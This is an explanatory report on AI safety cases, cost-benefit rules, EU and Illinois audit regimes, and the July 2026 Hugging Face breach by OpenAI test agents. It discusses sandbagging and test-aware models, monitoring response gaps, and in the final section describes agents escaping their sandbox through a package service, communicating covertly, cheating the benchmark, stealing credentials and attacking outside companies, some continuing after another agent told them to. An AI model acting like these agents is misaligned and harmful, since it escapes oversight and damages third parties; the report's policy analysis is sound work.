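### An argument that the model is too weak

The template uses an inability argument, in which the developer argues that a model couldn't cause the harm even without safeguards. The developer first describes the ways the model could contribute to a serious attack, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technically skilled person who is not a security expert uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.

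The developer then chooses tasks to stand in for the real attack. Goemans and colleagues suggest capture-the-flag exercises, in which a hacker must find text hidden in a computer system. To interpret the scores, the developer needs to know how well non-experts and trainee specialists do with only an internet search. If the model can't raise non-experts to the trainees' level, the developer can claim that it gives them no dangerous help.

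A low score might also mean that the evaluators didn't try hard enough. They should improve their prompts, give the model tools and train it on examples until more effort barely raises the score. Or the model might fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues thought this very unlikely for 2024 models, but developers can no longer dismiss it so easily, since some models now recognize when they are being tested.

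Even a completed template would leave several things untested:

| What the developer doesn't test | Reason for leaving it out | How the reason could fail |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of attack | Nobody can list them in advance, so the developer monitors for them and can withdraw the model | Harm may spread faster than the developer can react, and withdrawing a model is costly |
| Harder versions of known attacks | A model that can't help with the easiest attacks probably can't help with harder ones | A model may be bad at something people find easy and good at something they find hard |
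| Whether the review of the test tasks covered everything relevant | Assumed without evidence | Scores on separate tasks may not show what the model can do when it combines skills |
| Other causes of low scores, besides weak effort and sandbagging | Assumed without evidence | There may be a cause that nobody has thought of |

Testing only the easiest attacks saves the most money because one set of cheap tests replaces many expensive ones. But the template measures only whether the model makes attackers more skilled. A model that taught a criminal nothing could still let them carry out a thousand simple attacks instead of ten. Goemans and colleagues list this gap as a topic for later research.

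A developer can more easily justify relying on monitoring to catch new attacks if it can switch the model off. A developer that has published its model for anyone to download can't recall the copies, so it needs to foresee more of the risks before release.

### Models that are no longer too weak

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous abilities into two levels. A High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model could create unprecedented ones. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Critical model also needs them during development.

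In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might be at the Critical level for hacking, as reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI named Astra as its first model at that level in *Path to Astra*, published in September.

A developer can't use the cyber inability argument for a Critical model, because the developer has already accepted that the model may be able to do the harm. The case for leaving new kinds of attack untested is also much weaker. Goemans and colleagues could point out in 2024 that earlier language models had not led to any, but a Critical model is defined as one that might lead to them.

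The developer has to argue instead that its safeguards would stop the model, or that the model would behave well even though it could do harm. Inability arguments still apply to weaker models and to dangers for which a model is below the threshold. They also appear in arguments about safeguards, for example in the claim that a model can't escape its sandbox, the closed environment in which it runs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes testing this claim by having the company's strongest models try to break out. The test has the same weakness as the hacking tasks, since a failed attempt may mean only that the model didn't try hard enough.

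Safeguards also cost money for as long as the model runs. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covers. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern appearing. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm before they are expected to pause the activity, so a harmful agent could keep working for an hour after the concern appears.

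The 2024 template also covers only the decision to release a model, and mainly the risk that people will misuse it. It would not have covered the July 2026 breach of the AI company Hugging Face, which OpenAI's own agents carried out during a test.

### Which doubts a developer may accept

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two specialists in computer safety, developed a method called Assurance 2.0 for systems that are hard to handle with traditional safety cases. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) explains that they had seen such cases work poorly when engineers applied them to autonomous machines that use machine learning. According to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby hold that no single number can express confidence in a safety case. They separately assess the support for its claims, the objections to them, and the doubts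 that remain unresolved.

For each residual doubt, the developer considers how likely it is to be justified and how much harm would follow if it were. Bloomfield and Rushby allow the developer to accept a doubt if the resulting risk is tolerable or unavoidable. Otherwise, the developer has to change the system or find better evidence. The developer must accept a doubt deliberately and record the decision in the safety case, so that a reviewer can tell the doubt was not simply missed.

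For the coding agent in the earlier examples, an entry might record that nobody tested whether it can corrupt billing records. It could give the 0.1% estimate, the $5m loss and the $40,000 price of the test, and name the manager who accepted the risk. It could also state that the company will reconsider this decision if any customer reports such a fault.

A developer who records the doubts can also add them up. If a developer accepts 40 unrelated doubts, each with a 1% chance of being justified, there is a 33% chance that at least one of them is. Someone who approved them one at a time might never notice this combined risk. Goemans and colleagues require a separate claim that the risks are acceptable in total as well as individually, but their template does not include the proof of that claim.

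### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law uses the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle to decide when a company may leave a risk in place. In *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), the court compared the risk with the sacrifice needed to avert it, whether in money, time or trouble. A company may refuse a safety measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

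The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, expresses this with a disproportion factor. The company has to adopt a measure unless

cost / benefit > disproportion factor.

With a factor of 1, this is ordinary cost-benefit analysis. HSE has no formula for choosing the factor, but some of its divisions use rules of thumb from the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The factor is up to 3 for risks to workers, while for risks to the public it is 2 when the risk is low and 10 when it is high. A low risk to the public can therefore get a lower factor than a risk to workers.

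HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding each year. An explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. Eliminating this risk over the plant's 25-year life would be worth £9,283 at 2003 prices. Multiplying that value by 10 raises the most the company might have to spend to about £93,000.

The table applies factors of 1 and 10 to a £50,000 measure that would remove this risk. It also applies them to two checks on the coding agent, as if a regulator had extended the rule to AI. The deeper test for the malicious package raises the probability of detection from 60% to 90%, which avoids another $153,000 of expected harm, nearly all of it to outsiders.

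| Measure | Benefit | Cost | Required at factor 1? | Required at factor 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the explosion risk | £9,283 | £50,000 | No | Yes |
| Deeper test for a malicious package | $153,000 | $500,000 | No | Yes |
| Test for corrupted billing records | $2,500 | $40,000 | No | No |

Even a factor of 10 does not justify the billing test. The deeper test for the malicious package is harder to judge. On these estimates, it costs society $347,000 more than it saves, so requiring it is inefficient unless the true benefit is more than three times the estimate. For AI, the benefit could easily be that large, because so little is known about p and H.

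HSE also allows for such errors. If the inputs could be wrong by a factor of three, a company has not made a convincing case for refusing a measure whose ratio of cost to benefit is less than three times the disproportion factor. With a disproportion factor of 10 and this margin for error, the chemical company could justify refusing only a measure that cost more than about £280,000.

HSE's rules on delay would matter a great deal to AI developers. A company that halts production to install a safety measure may count the lost output as a cost. But if the company can produce the same output later, it may count little more than the interest on the delayed income. AI developers could argue that their losses are permanent because newer models will soon replace the one they are holding back.

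HSE doesn't let a company use cost-benefit analysis to justify an intolerable risk or avoid a legal duty. A company also can't use it to reject established good practice, unless its alternative is clearly at least as effective. The rule on good practice gives inspectors a firm starting point in older industries, where engineers agree on what a safe plant needs. AI developers have few agreed standards, so a regulator applying the rule to them would depend more heavily on uncertain estimates.

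### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed moving the safety case earlier, by requiring developers to document the safety of a training run before continuing it. The proposal concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a grading system rewards its successes.

卜淑情, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the proposed documents. They would cover three kinds of protection:

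- In training, people and AI agents would look for flawed tasks that reward a model for cheating. The developer would also track whether the model recognizes tests.
- For containment, the developer would keep attacking its own sandboxes to find gaps, and would store records of the agents' activity in a form that nobody can alter.
- For monitoring, the developer would set a deadline for responding to urgent alerts. If nobody responded in time, the training run would pause automatically.

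Someone from another team would look for weaknesses in the argument and write a dissent report, and the training team would have to reply. The case would then go to senior leaders, including a research head, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom could veto the run. The board's safety committee could read the case, and auditors would get enough access to check it. The company would also have a plan ready for pausing every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermined the case.

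OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practices. The guidelines don't cover internal use of the model or its release to customers, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. In November, the company said it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and then to release.

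OpenAI has not settled who could overrule the company if its leaders approved a weak case. On 1 December, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported a further proposal from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. Companies would have to prove their safeguards adequate before a model crossed an agreed level of ability. Altman and Brockman left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

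The choice of reviewers matters because a pause costs the company money, while outsiders may bear much of the harm from a bad run. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the proposal but objected that it concentrates the vetoes at one level of management. He would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October, urged the company to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors. One of them had co-led its safety-case programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. That fear would make dissent reports much less useful.

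### Persuasive arguments and missing evidence

A safety case can persuade readers without enough evidence. The people who write it usually want to reach a particular conclusion, and a long chain of well-supported claims can distract from a condition that nobody has checked. Researchers who draft these cases acknowledge the danger. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches another inability argument but explicitly does not claim that a case built that way would be sound, even for near-future models. Mowshowitz distrusts listing risks and answering them one by one, because the list may omit the risk that matters. He doubts that OpenAI's proposal, even if fully carried out, would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

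It is also difficult to quantify how much confidence a safety case deserves. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, and suggest that later versions should give probabilities. Suppose a case needs six claims to be true, and experts are 95% confident in each. If errors in the claims are independent, the probability that all six are true is 0.95^6, or about 74%. If the claims can only be false together, because they rest on one shared assumption, the probability is 95%. If at most one claim can be false, it is 70%. Experts rarely know how the errors are related, and their 95% confidence in each claim is itself a judgement.

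*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) has a more modest aim. It applies Assurance 2.0 to frontier AI in the hope that the resulting numbers will help people compare options, even if they can't establish how safe a system is. For example, if skipping an outside review lowered confidence in one of the six claims to 85%, the combined figure would fall from 74% to 66%. Both figures may be wrong, but they give the developer a rough idea of how much the review matters. The paper also proposes a way to decide which defeaters to investigate first, which helps a developer with a limited budget. Few engineers have adopted the method. In a study of 19 practitioners that the paper cites, at most two named Assurance 2.0 as a way of gaining confidence.

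*Clear, Compelling Arguments* emphasizes that in established practice, engineers start a safety case when they begin developing a system and maintain it until the system is retired. Starting early would help with missing evidence, because a team that finds a gap before training can still plan a test for it, while a team that finds it a week before release has a strong reason to argue that the gap doesn't matter.

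Outsiders can also look for gaps in a safety case. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations to assess its safety work from inside the company, partly to complement its safety cases. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will spend four months examining four claims: that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, that demanding tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

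Critics say the assessors will see too little. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

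Apollo's terms give readers some protection against hidden gaps. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo will also list the questions it could not assess.

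## The EU code of practice and Illinois's audit law: coverage fixed by rule

Auditing standards ask for reasonable assurance that a company's accounts are free of significant errors. This is a high level of confidence that falls short of certainty, because auditors check only a sample of the records and rely partly on what managers tell them. Auditors decide in advance how large an error they can overlook and how much risk of missing a larger one they will accept. The European Union and Illinois have now written rules for AI that also settle some of these questions in advance. Under these rules, a developer can't skip an outside check just because the check costs more than it would save the company.

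### Reasonable assurance

An error in the accounts is material if it could change the decisions of people who rely on them, such as investors and lenders. Auditors often start with a threshold of about 5% of profit before tax. For a company that earns $100m before tax, they would plan their work to find errors that add up to $5m or more. They could ignore a $40,000 mistake on one invoice, unless it pointed to fraud or to many similar mistakes.

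Audit risk is the chance that the auditor approves accounts that contain a material error. Auditors calculate it as

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk.

Inherent risk is the chance that a material error arises. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks fail to catch it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests miss it too. Detection risk is therefore 1 − d, where d is the detection probability in the coverage rule.

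Suppose the auditor aims for an audit risk of 5%, sets inherent risk at 100%, the worst case, and judges that the company's controls would miss half of all material errors. Detection risk can then be 5% / (100% × 50%), or 10%. The table shows how the sample grows as controls get worse, assuming that a material error would affect at least 2% of invoices and that the auditor recognizes every wrong invoice in the sample.

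| Control risk | Highest detection risk allowed | Invoices to check |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 69 |
| 50% | 10% | 114 |
| 100% | 5% | 149 |

A company with good controls gets a lighter audit. But the formula doesn't include the harm from a missed error or the price of a check, so an auditor who needs to check 114 invoices can't stop at 60 by arguing that the rest aren't worth the expense.

An AI auditor could use the same formula but would struggle to estimate its inputs, because nobody has decades of records on how often a developer's safeguards fail. A cautious auditor who set both inherent and control risk at 100% would need tests that find 95% of dangerous faults. Some AI models also behave differently when tested, a problem auditors don't have with invoices.

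Multiplying the risks can also understate the combined risk if the developer's controls and the auditor's tests share a weakness. If the controls miss half of all faults and the tests miss a tenth, 5% of faults get past both when the misses are unrelated, but 10% do when the controls also miss every fault that the tests miss.

### When the EU code asks for less

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers can sign the AI Office's voluntary *Code of Practice* (2025), which sets out one way to meet these duties but states that following it isn't conclusive proof of compliance.

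The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code on systemic risk, requires a developer to assess at least four dangers before releasing a model: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control; large-scale hacking; and harmful manipulation. Qualified independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model or the developer searched for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any.

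A model can serve as the safe reference if it meets all of these conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025. Alternatively, it has gone through the full risk assessment, the developer found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, has received the report.
- The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The code assumes this for the developer's own models.
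- Nobody has other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then counts as similarly safe or safer, for one particular danger, under three further conditions:

- After a fresh search for risks, the developer doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way for the harm to come about.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on up-to-date lightweight benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the danger. The developer can disregard a minor increase that doesn't materially raise the risk.
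- The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is materially higher.

The developer must allow a safety margin for measurement errors and missing information, and justify its conclusion to the AI Office. In return, for that danger, it doesn't need outside evaluators or have to give outsiders free access to study the model after release. If the model qualifies for every danger, the developer can also skip the updated report otherwise due every six months for its most capable models. A separate provision lets the developer reduce its own testing by reusing any parts of earlier assessments that still apply. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

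### Whether the exemptions follow risk

The idea behind the similarity exemption is sound. Suppose an outside evaluation costs $500,000 and has a 50% chance of catching a fault that would cause $1bn of harm, if the model has one. Under the coverage rule, the evaluation is worth buying if the chance of such a fault is above 0.1%. That chance may well be higher than 0.1% for a new model, but it may not be for a slightly weaker version of a model that outsiders have already tested.

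The exemption could also prevent wasted effort as more models cross the 10^25 threshold. The chairs of the group that drafted the chapter assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years, most of them well behind the frontier.

The conditions, however, follow risk only loosely. A model that was on sale before July 2025 can be the reference even if it was never assessed under the code. Small increases can also add up. If each new model scores 3% higher than its reference and then becomes the reference for the next, the tenth successor will score 34% higher than the original. Appendix 2, which sets out the exemption, does not limit the length of such a chain.

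The condition about known differences gives developers an incentive to test less. Lightweight benchmarks measure a model's abilities, but a new model with the same abilities might be more likely to deceive its users. A developer that never tested for this would have no known difference to report. The comparison also leaves out the number of users, which the chapter elsewhere lists as a source of risk. If a model has the same chance of causing harm per user as its predecessor but ten times as many users, the expected harm is ten times as large.

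A large developer can compare a new model with its own previous one, but a small developer usually doesn't have enough access to a rival's model to use it as a reference. The small developer may therefore need outside evaluators even for a model weaker than one already on the market.

The exemption for a failed search depends on the supply of evaluators, not on the risk. The developer must start looking early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and promptly notify any evaluators it identifies. If it still can't appoint anyone qualified, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. This helps, but the developer decides how much to allow. Evaluators are likely to be scarcest for subjects that need rare expertise, such as biological weapons, where a missed fault could do the most harm.

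When outsiders take part, the code calls for better conditions than those given to the testers mentioned earlier, who had only days to study a new model. Evaluators should get adequate computing power, enough time and, where appropriate, access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

The AI Office can also check some test records itself, because the developer's report must include at least five randomly chosen records from each relevant test. If 10% of a test's records show a problem, a random five have a 41% chance of including at least one of those. The AI Office can ask for more, and 30 records would raise the chance to 96%.

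### What Illinois requires

Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed a bill, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois became the third American state, after California and New York, to impose safety and transparency duties on large AI developers. It was the first to require them to hire outside auditors.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires "large frontier developers" to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify if that is later. A company qualifies if it has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500m in the previous year.

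The auditor checks compliance with section 10 of the act. That section requires the developer to:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- publish a report with each new model, including a summary of its risk assessments;
- send the state summaries of its assessments of risks from using models internally, normally every three months;
- make no materially false or misleading statements about these risks or its compliance with the framework.

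The duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours is in a different section, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the developer met that deadline.

The act's definition of catastrophic risk serves some of the same purpose as materiality in a financial audit. It covers single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1bn of property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with certain weapons, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaped its developer's or user's control. The malicious package in the first section, which would cost outsiders $50m, is far below the $1bn threshold, so a developer could comply fully without ever testing for it.

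| | EU code | Illinois act |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Signatories with general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500m in revenue |
| What outsiders check | The model's abilities, tendencies and effects | Compliance with section 10, including the developer's own framework |
| When | Before release and after certain major changes | Once a year from 2028 |
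| Who chooses them | The developer | The developer |
| Ways to avoid the check | A similarly safe model, or no qualified evaluator | Compliance with a federal rule that requires equivalent audits |
| What the public sees | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where necessary | A summary of the audit and a redacted copy |

A developer that breaks the act, including by skipping the audit, faces a fine of up to $1m for the first violation and up to $3m for later ones. These amounts are small for companies of this size. In the earlier model of random audits, a developer caught lying lost its gain and also paid a fine, but the act imposes only the fine. A developer that gained $10m from a first false statement would still have at least $9m of it left after the fine, even if an audit was certain to expose the lie. Bad publicity or lawsuits under other laws could reduce or eliminate that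 profit.

### A developer can follow its framework and still release a dangerous model

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to do the 100 runs from the earlier hacking example, which were too short to show that the agent could break into the network. An Illinois auditor finds all 100 runs in the logs and reports that the developer complied. An evaluator who tested the model with a larger token budget might discover the ability, but the act doesn't require the auditor to test the model.

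Compliance audits are better at finding false claims about the past. An auditor can use records and interviews to establish that a developer invented test runs, raised a danger threshold after seeing the results, or gave its head of safety no real authority.

A developer audited against its own framework has a reason to make vague, undemanding promises, because breaking them can lead to a fine. The act lists ten subjects that the framework must address, such as how the developer identifies dangerous abilities and secures its models against theft, but it lets the developer choose the thresholds and methods. The developer must publish and justify any material change within 30 days, so outsiders can at least see when it weakens a promise.

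Under the EU code, outsiders test the model's behaviour, but the developer reviews its own adherence to its framework, normally once a year, and brings in external assurance only "as appropriate". Illinois's law has the opposite gap, so a company covered by both would have outsiders check both its model's behaviour and its adherence to its framework.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues proposed audits that would examine both how a company makes decisions and how its systems behave. The audits would cover four categories of risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour, such as an error that damages a user's or an outsider's property; poor information security, such as the theft of a model; and social effects, such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm. In each category, auditors would verify the company's claims and compare its practices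 with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Unlike the Illinois act, these audits would cover the $50m malicious package.

The proposal's levels of depth are called AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The limits in the last column follow from how Brundage and colleagues define each level.

| Level | What auditors do | What they still can't exclude |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Audit a particular system for a limited time, relying heavily on information from the company | Deception by the company, and risks elsewhere in the organization |
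| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole | Deception that the company hides well |
| AAL-3 | Take still fewer of the company's statements for granted | Some significant deception |
| AAL-4 | Verify continuously, with methods that can rule out significant deception | Faults that neither the company nor the auditors know about |

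AAL-1 is the highest level anyone achieves today. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible. So for the next few years, a company could get a clean audit even if it had lied about something important. Even AAL-4 would establish only that the company was honest, and an honest company can still be wrong about its model.

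Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as a company changes its model or the software around it. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. Under the Illinois schedule, a developer that released a new model every two months would release about six between audits.

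Some of the proposal's contributors work for organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, that evaluate AI models and would probably benefit from wider auditing. This is a reason to want independent evidence on how much auditing is worth paying for, though it doesn't affect the logic of the levels.

### Who does the auditing in other industries

Illinois leaves the auditing to private firms. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) studied who does the auditing in nine high-risk areas, mainly in the United States, including aircraft safety, cybersecurity at nuclear plants, radio devices and company accounts. They scored each area on how uncertain its risks are, how much harm third parties could suffer, how costly it is to verify compliance and how sensitive the information is. Public bodies did more of the auditing where these scores were high, and also where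 a few firms dominated the market.

In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in designing the audits, collecting the evidence and judging it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government only oversees the auditors. Stein and colleagues explain the difference as a trade-off between efficiency and independence. Private firms can usually handle many routine audits more efficiently, but independence matters more when an error could hurt many outsiders and few people could spot it.

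The study describes what governments do in only nine cases, and its measures are rough. For example, it uses the invasiveness of an audit to stand in for the cost of verification. Stein and colleagues didn't measure how well the audits worked and don't claim that high verification costs cause governments to step in. Political history also shaped each system, so the pattern can't prove that state inspectors would do better than the private auditors in Illinois.

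For AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. They say private firms under public oversight could audit governance and security, and run tests that need only the model's inputs and outputs. Illinois's compliance audits are mostly about governance, so using private firms fits this advice. Letting the developer choose the firm fits less well, because Stein and colleagues consider that suitable only where people understand the risks well and the tests are standardized.

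Public auditing would also need many staff. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of people, though they call this a first approximation. The chairs who drafted the EU chapter urged the European Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people.

### Objections to compulsory audits

Cost is the easiest objection to answer for the companies that Illinois's law covers. A $3m audit, within the range that Brundage and colleagues estimate, would cost a developer with $500m in revenue 0.6% of that revenue. Counting everyone's losses, the audit would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a $1bn accident that year by 0.3 percentage points. Nobody has shown that an audit lowers the risk by that much, but the required improvement is small. The main economic argument for making audits compulsory is that the developer may see less benefit from one, because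 it would bear only part of the loss from an accident.

Delay is a bigger concern in Europe, where the outside evaluation comes before release and may take four weeks. An Illinois developer doesn't have to wait for its auditor to release a model.

The shortage of auditors is harder to fix. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for frontier AI developers, reported that few organizations could assess frontier models rigorously and securely, and that the lack of technical standards makes assessments inconsistent. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but few such standards exist yet for frontier AI.

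The Illinois act has no exemption for developers that can't find an auditor. The 2028 start gives firms time to hire, and there are few developers to audit. Specialists could also work as subcontractors for larger firms, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. If demand still exceeds supply, developers may hire auditors who can work through a checklist but can't judge whether a test was any good.

Both sets of rules leave the auditor dependent on the developer. Illinois forbids the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and forbids fees that depend on the audit's result. But a developer can still hire a different firm the following year, so its auditor has the same reason to be lenient as auditors in Gujarat had before the experiment there.

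Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. The Illinois act already makes large developers share the state's costs of running it, so legislators could add the auditors' fees to that charge and let the state assign the auditors.

The EU code gives evaluators free access to certain models after release, but this doesn't cover their salaries. Under the code, developers can't normally delay publication of evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days, and they can't retaliate against evaluators who follow its rules.

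In Illinois, auditors will have a legal right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, though the developer can make them read documents on its premises and restrict note-taking. This right is still firmer than that of the assessors inside OpenAI, whose access depends on their agreements with the company. Either group could end up arguing with a developer over which documents it needs.

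Industry lobbyists opposed compulsory outside assessment while the EU was drafting its code. They argued that it would use up scarce risk-management resources without clear benefits, and that the AI Act didn't require it. They wanted the code merely to encourage outside assessment, and only when a model posed more risk than existing ones, the developer lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself, and qualified outsiders were available.

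The final code kept outside evaluation as the default, but its two exemptions resemble the lobbyists' conditions about added risk and available evaluators. It didn't exempt developers that have enough expertise of their own, and it was right to reject that condition, because skilled employees still work for a company that wants to release the model. The lobbyists had a stronger point about the benefits of outside evaluation, which remain largely unmeasured. Regulators could start to measure them by having a second team repeat a sample of evaluations and recording how often it finds something the developer missed.

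In late 2026, compulsory audits in Illinois are still more than a year away, and signing the EU code is voluntary. Levi and colleagues describe the state laws as an emerging patchwork, which could leave developers with overlapping duties. The Illinois act partly addresses this by letting a developer comply with a federal rule instead, provided the state designates that rule as a substitute and the rule requires independent audits at least as strict as those in Illinois.

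## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026: unchecked risk that fell on outsiders

The EU code calls for tests of a model's hacking ability, but such tests can cause harm. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for this ability escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had no part in the test, yet its staff had to detect the attack, stop it and repair the damage. A developer planning such a test therefore has to decide how thoroughly to check the test environment as well as the model.

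### What OpenAI had assumed

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. Each task requires an agent to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company ran the benchmark without the safeguards it applies for customers because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. The breach involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, and a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release. Most of the damage came from the research model.

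OpenAI assumed that each agent was confined to its own sandbox, with no direct internet connection and no way to contact other agents. But the agents could download software packages through a service on OpenAI's network that had internet access, so their isolation depended on their being unable to misuse that service. OpenAI states in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had "tested and validated" the sandbox, but the tests had missed previously unknown flaws in the package service.

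OpenAI also didn't know whether every task could be solved. No model had produced a correct answer to 198 of them, and the benchmark's creators say that some may be impossible. The 198 tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the breach. Dropping them all would have reduced the risk but made the benchmark less useful, because some may be solvable but very hard, and solving one would show that a model had reached a new level of skill.

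A third gap was in monitoring. OpenAI already had programs that checked a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, and it used them on many of its training runs but not on these tests.

### What the agents did

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research work on its premises for six days. They examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through the package service, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

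The agents were trying to pass the test. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked, although early coverage, including an article in Fortune (2026), described them as looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Most had already cheated to work out the data they were supposed to retrieve, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had got it. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

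Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took passwords and keys, and copied four private code repositories and some private data. Some agents recognized that this was outside their task and refused to take part. Others raised the same concern but carried on, one of them because another agent had told it to.

METR warns that its investigation had limits. The transcripts were so long that the researchers left much of the analysis to AI tools that were often unreliable, and a small part of the agents' activity was missing from the data. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report.

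### Who paid for the damage

Hugging Face detected the attack with its own monitoring and announced it on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI's systems raised an alarm three days later, and OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and advised users to replace their access tokens. The timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reconstructs about 17,600 actions by the attackers.

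The agents had also left harmless benchmark files across Hugging Face's systems, and staff struggled to tell these from hostile code. They rebuilt any system they had doubts about. In total, they rebuilt around a third of the company's infrastructure, according to a post-mortem by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, cited in Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked its requests because the requests contained real attack code. It had to use a model it could run on its own machines instead.

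The agents also took over an application that belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud-computing company, and launched attacks from it. They stored files in a stranger's account at another service.

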